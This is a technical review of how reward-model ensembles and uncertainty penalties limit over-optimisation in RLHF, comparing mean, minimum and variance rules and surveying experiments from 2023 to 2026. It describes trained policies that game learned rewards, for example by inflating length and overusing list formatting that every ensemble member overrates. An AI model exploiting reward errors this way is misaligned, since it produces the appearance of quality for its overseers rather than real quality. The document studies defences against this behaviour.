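A reward model can predict human choices well on ordinary answers and still be badly wrong about a few strange ones. If it scores some of these too high, a policy trained to maximise the learned reward will produce them more often, because training reinforces high-reward answers whether or not they are good. True quality usually rises with the learned reward at first, then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. An uncertainty estimate can prevent this only if it is large where the learned reward is too high.

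The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Suppose the errors in the rewards have mean zero, standard deviation s and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the chosen answer's reward is then too high by at most s√(2 log n) on average. The limit is 2.9s for 64 answers and 4.3s for 12,500.

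Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further from its starting point. To limit this, developers subtract a KL penalty, γ log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], from the reward of each answer, where π_ref is the policy before training and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies in the same way whether or not the reward model is reliable for that answer.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

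Three common defences train the policy to maximise the ensemble members' mean reward, their minimum, or their mean minus λ times their variance. The table shows how each rule works with five members and λ = 0.5. In every row, the alternative is an ordinary answer with a true reward of 2, which all five members score correctly. A rule therefore chooses the row's answer if it gives that answer a score above 2.

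| Answer | True reward | Members' rewards | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member 4 too high | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One member 8 too high | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Four members 3 too high | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| All members 3 too high | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Good but unfamiliar | 4 | 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

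The mean works when one member makes a moderate error but fails when the error is large. The variance penalty works in both cases but fails when most members are wrong. The minimum works as long as at least one member is right. In the last row, the variance penalty and the minimum both reject an excellent answer because the members disagree about it. The minimum also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows, even though the posterior stays the same. For normally distributed rewards, it is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five members and 1.9 with 20.

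Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

r̃ = −γ log[ (1/K) Σ_k exp(−r_k/γ) ].

r̃ is the lowest value, over all ways of weighting the members, of the weighted average reward plus a penalty of γ times the KL divergence from equal weights. It approaches the members' mean when γ is very large, because the penalty keeps the weights nearly equal, and their minimum when γ is close to zero. If the posterior is normal, r̃ is exactly the mean minus 1/(2γ) times the variance, so λ should be 1/(2γ).

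With γ = 1 (λ = 0.5), the full formula gives 1.2 for the answer in the second row. The variance penalty gives −2.5, which is lower than any member's reward, so no weighted average of the members' rewards could be that low. In the last row, the full formula gives 2.2 and accepts the good answer. The formula still fails when four or five members are wrong.

Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same γ as in the KL penalty, so λ would not need tuning. This seems far too cautious. A typical KL penalty of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but the first experiments with language models used λ between 0.1 and 0.5. A variance estimated from five members also has a standard error of 71%, and a large λ would multiply that error.

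### Why no rule can detect a shared error

In the fourth row, all the members give the answer a reward of 4, as they would if its true reward were 4. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. So no calculation that uses only the scores can detect a shared error, however many members there are.

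*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the ensemble members are unbiased, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of members. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many members. If the members share a bias, the policy converges just as reliably to the one that is best for the biased reward.

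### The first experiments with language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to test these rules on language models. Its models are very small by current standards, but later studies still use its design, which adapts earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A reward model with 7 billion weights, trained on human preferences, stands in for the true reward and labels the comparisons. Much smaller reward models are trained on those labels. Researchers can therefore measure this stand-in for true quality at every stage without asking people.

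The policy had 1.4 billion weights, and the learned reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 prompts, but with different random initialisations of the last layer and different data orders. Coste and colleagues ran the main comparisons once with clean labels and once with 25% of them flipped, to approximate how often human labellers disagree.

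With best-of-n selection and n up to 12,500, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The size of these gains depends on the large n, because the single models' true reward had already started to fall at that point.

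In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also limited useful improvement. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean, but only about 20% when the variance was penalised. This is direct evidence that optimisation moves the policy towards answers on which members disagree, and that penalising disagreement keeps it away from them.

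Ensembles of four members did about as well as ensembles of five and noticeably better than ensembles of three. The results also changed little across a wide range of λ, which is reassuring because nobody has a reliable way to choose λ in advance.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels instead and reached less optimistic conclusions. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members fine-tuned from one language model are too similar. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with those whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

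All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed more on answers that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average reward it assigned rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. The improvement was therefore about a tenth smaller when scored by models with the same pretraining, and about a quarter smaller when scored by models with different pretraining.

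The next table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to one from the original policy. Each ensemble member had 3 billion weights.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
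| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining seeds helped on both tasks, by 2.7 and 1.1 percentage points when selecting by the mean. The mean did at least as well as the cautious rules here, unlike in the experiments with simulated labels, probably in part because choosing among 64 answers gives much less opportunity to exploit errors than choosing among 12,500.

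The errors were clearer with reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward that the larger model assigned to summaries from policies trained on a single reward model or on the mean of an ensemble. In each cell, the first number is for a KL penalty of 0.1 and the second for 0.01.

| Size of each member | Single model | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.40, −1.78 | −0.39, −1.31 | −0.37, −0.82 |
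| 770 million | 0.76, 1.43 | 0.78, 1.56 | 0.86, 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.79, 1.73 | 1.07, 2.36 | 0.96, 2.37 |

With the smallest members, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse in all three columns, so even using members with different pretraining did not prevent over-optimisation. With the largest members, the two ensembles did about equally well, and both did much better than a single model. The larger model may score the summaries too highly, because it was trained on the same preference data. A separate language model that was not trained on those data showed more over-optimisation.

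### Errors that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the trained policies that every ensemble member rewarded. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training, around 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original posts. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

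Different pretraining seeds did not prevent any of this. The preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so every ensemble member could learn to reward length and extend that pattern far beyond the data. Bootstrapping would probably not help either, because a pattern that runs through the whole data set will also appear in nearly every resample.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, but optimisation moves the policy away from it. Away from that boundary, the ensemble members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, which results in low disagreement and a high reward, as in the fourth row of the earlier example.

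### Cheaper ensembles

Repeated pretraining is too expensive for most developers, so later work has mostly reduced the cost of each ensemble member. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, used LoRA adapters on a shared model and encouraged the adapters to differ. On a summarisation task with four random seeds, maximising the ensemble's mean reward still caused significant over-optimisation. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty eliminated the over-optimisation and raised the true reward, again measured by a larger reward model. The penalised policies had a lower learned reward. Zhai and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty discourages unfamiliar answers, whether good or bad.

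An ensemble of small heads can also be enough. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), policies reached a similar true reward whether they were trained on three linear heads sharing one 1.3-billion-weight model or on three full models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a direct comparison in which adapters protected against overoptimisation better than linear heads, which all depend on the same features.

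*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble. For best-of-n selection, it subtracts a separately trained estimate of each answer's unfamiliarity from the reward model's score. Because this estimate doesn't depend on disagreement between ensemble members, it could in principle flag an answer that they would all overrate.

### A stronger pull where the reward is uncertain

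Banerjee and Gopalan leave the reward as it is and strengthen the KL penalty for uncertain answers. In the method of Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, the policy maximises the average of

r_k(x, y) − c σ²(x, y) log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

where r_k is the reward from a single member, σ² is the variance across all the members and c is a constant. They state that the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r_k/(cσ²)). This can't be right, because the result depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward. Take two answers that are equally likely at the start, with rewards of 2 and 1, variances of 4 and 1, and c = 1. The formula gives the first answer a probability of 38%, but subtracting 3 from both rewards changes this to 85%. The correct solution first subtracts whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one, and gives 33% in both cases. Training maximises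 the objective directly, so the mistake does not affect the experiments.

Their main theorem concerns a simplified version that limits the squared change in probabilities instead of the KL divergence. It guarantees that the variance-aware policy is no more likely than one trained without variances to be worse than the original policy. Banerjee and colleagues' 2025 follow-up illustrates this with an example of three possible answers, where the chance of ending up worse falls from 39% to 0.15%.

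The theorem assumes that the variances are known and that the errors are normally distributed, independent across answers and zero on average. The last assumption rules out shared errors. If all the variances are equal, the two policies are equally risky, so the method helps only when some rewards are much more certain than others.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the best achievable true reward, but the paper states the bound's probability the wrong way round. According to the proof, the bound holds with probability 1 − exp(−b²/N), where b is the weight on the uncertainty term and N is the number of possible question–answer pairs. For a probability of 95%, b would have to be about 1,700 with a million pairs, and the number of possible pairs is far larger than a million.

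In the first experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens. The ensemble had ten linear heads on a frozen model with 2 billion weights. Each head supplied the reward for four of the variance-aware runs, and a larger reward model judged the results. The 40 variance-aware policies had an average true reward of 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, and the ordinary ones averaged 0.34 with a variance of 0.06. The original model scored 0.19. The method made the outcome more predictable here but apparently not safer, since about 39% of the variance-aware policies would be worse than the original if the results were normally distributed, against 27% of the ordinary ones.

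The follow-up paper reports a much better result for the same policy model and a similar ensemble, this time with the mean of the members as the reward. The average reward was 0.34 with variances and 0.31 without, and the share of policies worse than the original fell from 29% to 5%. The paper doesn't explain why the earlier loss of average reward disappeared.

The follow-up also trained a policy with 7 billion weights, without using an ensemble. A large language model gave each text a range of scores. Training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. With one scoring model, the share of policies worse than the original fell from 36% to 7%, but with another it fell only from 48% to 41%. Average rewards did not change. The errors in this test average zero by construction, so the test shows that the method handles random noise, but not whether it handles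 shared errors.

### Dropout in place of an ensemble

No published study seems to have compared dropout with an ensemble while keeping the rest of a pessimistic training procedure the same. The closest are the Atari experiments of Brown and colleagues, whose agents maximised the average reward without an uncertainty penalty, and the experiments of Shin and colleagues, who used the uncertainty only to choose comparisons. *RewardUQ* leaves out reinforcement learning because its side effects could obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

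Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that dropout would miss the same shared errors. The formula for last-layer dropout suggests a different weakness. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives list formatting, measured by x, a weight of 1.39. Their variance is then zero, and the penalised reward rises with x without limit. With a dropout rate of 0.5, a single model with this weight has a variance of 1.93x². Subtracting half of that gives a penalised reward of 1.39x − 0.97x², which peaks at x = 0.72. Dropout would therefore stop the policy from exaggerating list formatting, but it would restrain accuracy in the same way if accuracy had the same weight. Whether that would help overall is an open question, and in the Atari tests dropout gave a high lower bound to the idle policy, which was worthless.

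### Results from 2026

More varied ensemble members have not solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was the average confidence of four language models that an answer was correct. One was the model being trained, and the other three came from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average reward kept rising. The four models therefore shared exploitable errors, even though their pretraining differed by much more than a random seed. The experiment tested only the mean of the models' confidence.

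Afrin and Shihab compared several selection rules on the same kind of problem. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models from three families scored them. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and selecting by the best single model did so for 7.5%. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, which is one problem more than the mean. In a separate test, averaging four models reduced the error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would.

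*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used a bootstrapped ensemble of three reward models with 1.7 billion weights each. It first trained policies on fixed data, varying how strongly they were kept close to the original model, then continued training them on new answers. Keeping policies closer to the original model in the first stage made reward hacking worse in the second, although this caution should have made the second stage safer.

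Detecting an error that the ensemble's members share requires information from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the ensemble's scores with two other measures of quality, such as an automatic check of the answer and an unrelated reward model. If the errors of these two measures are independent of each other and of the ensemble's error, they cancel in a covariance, which leaves the variance of the ensemble's error, including the part its members share. On GSM8K, they had only 80 pairs of answers, so the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical estimate of 0.017. They calculate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.
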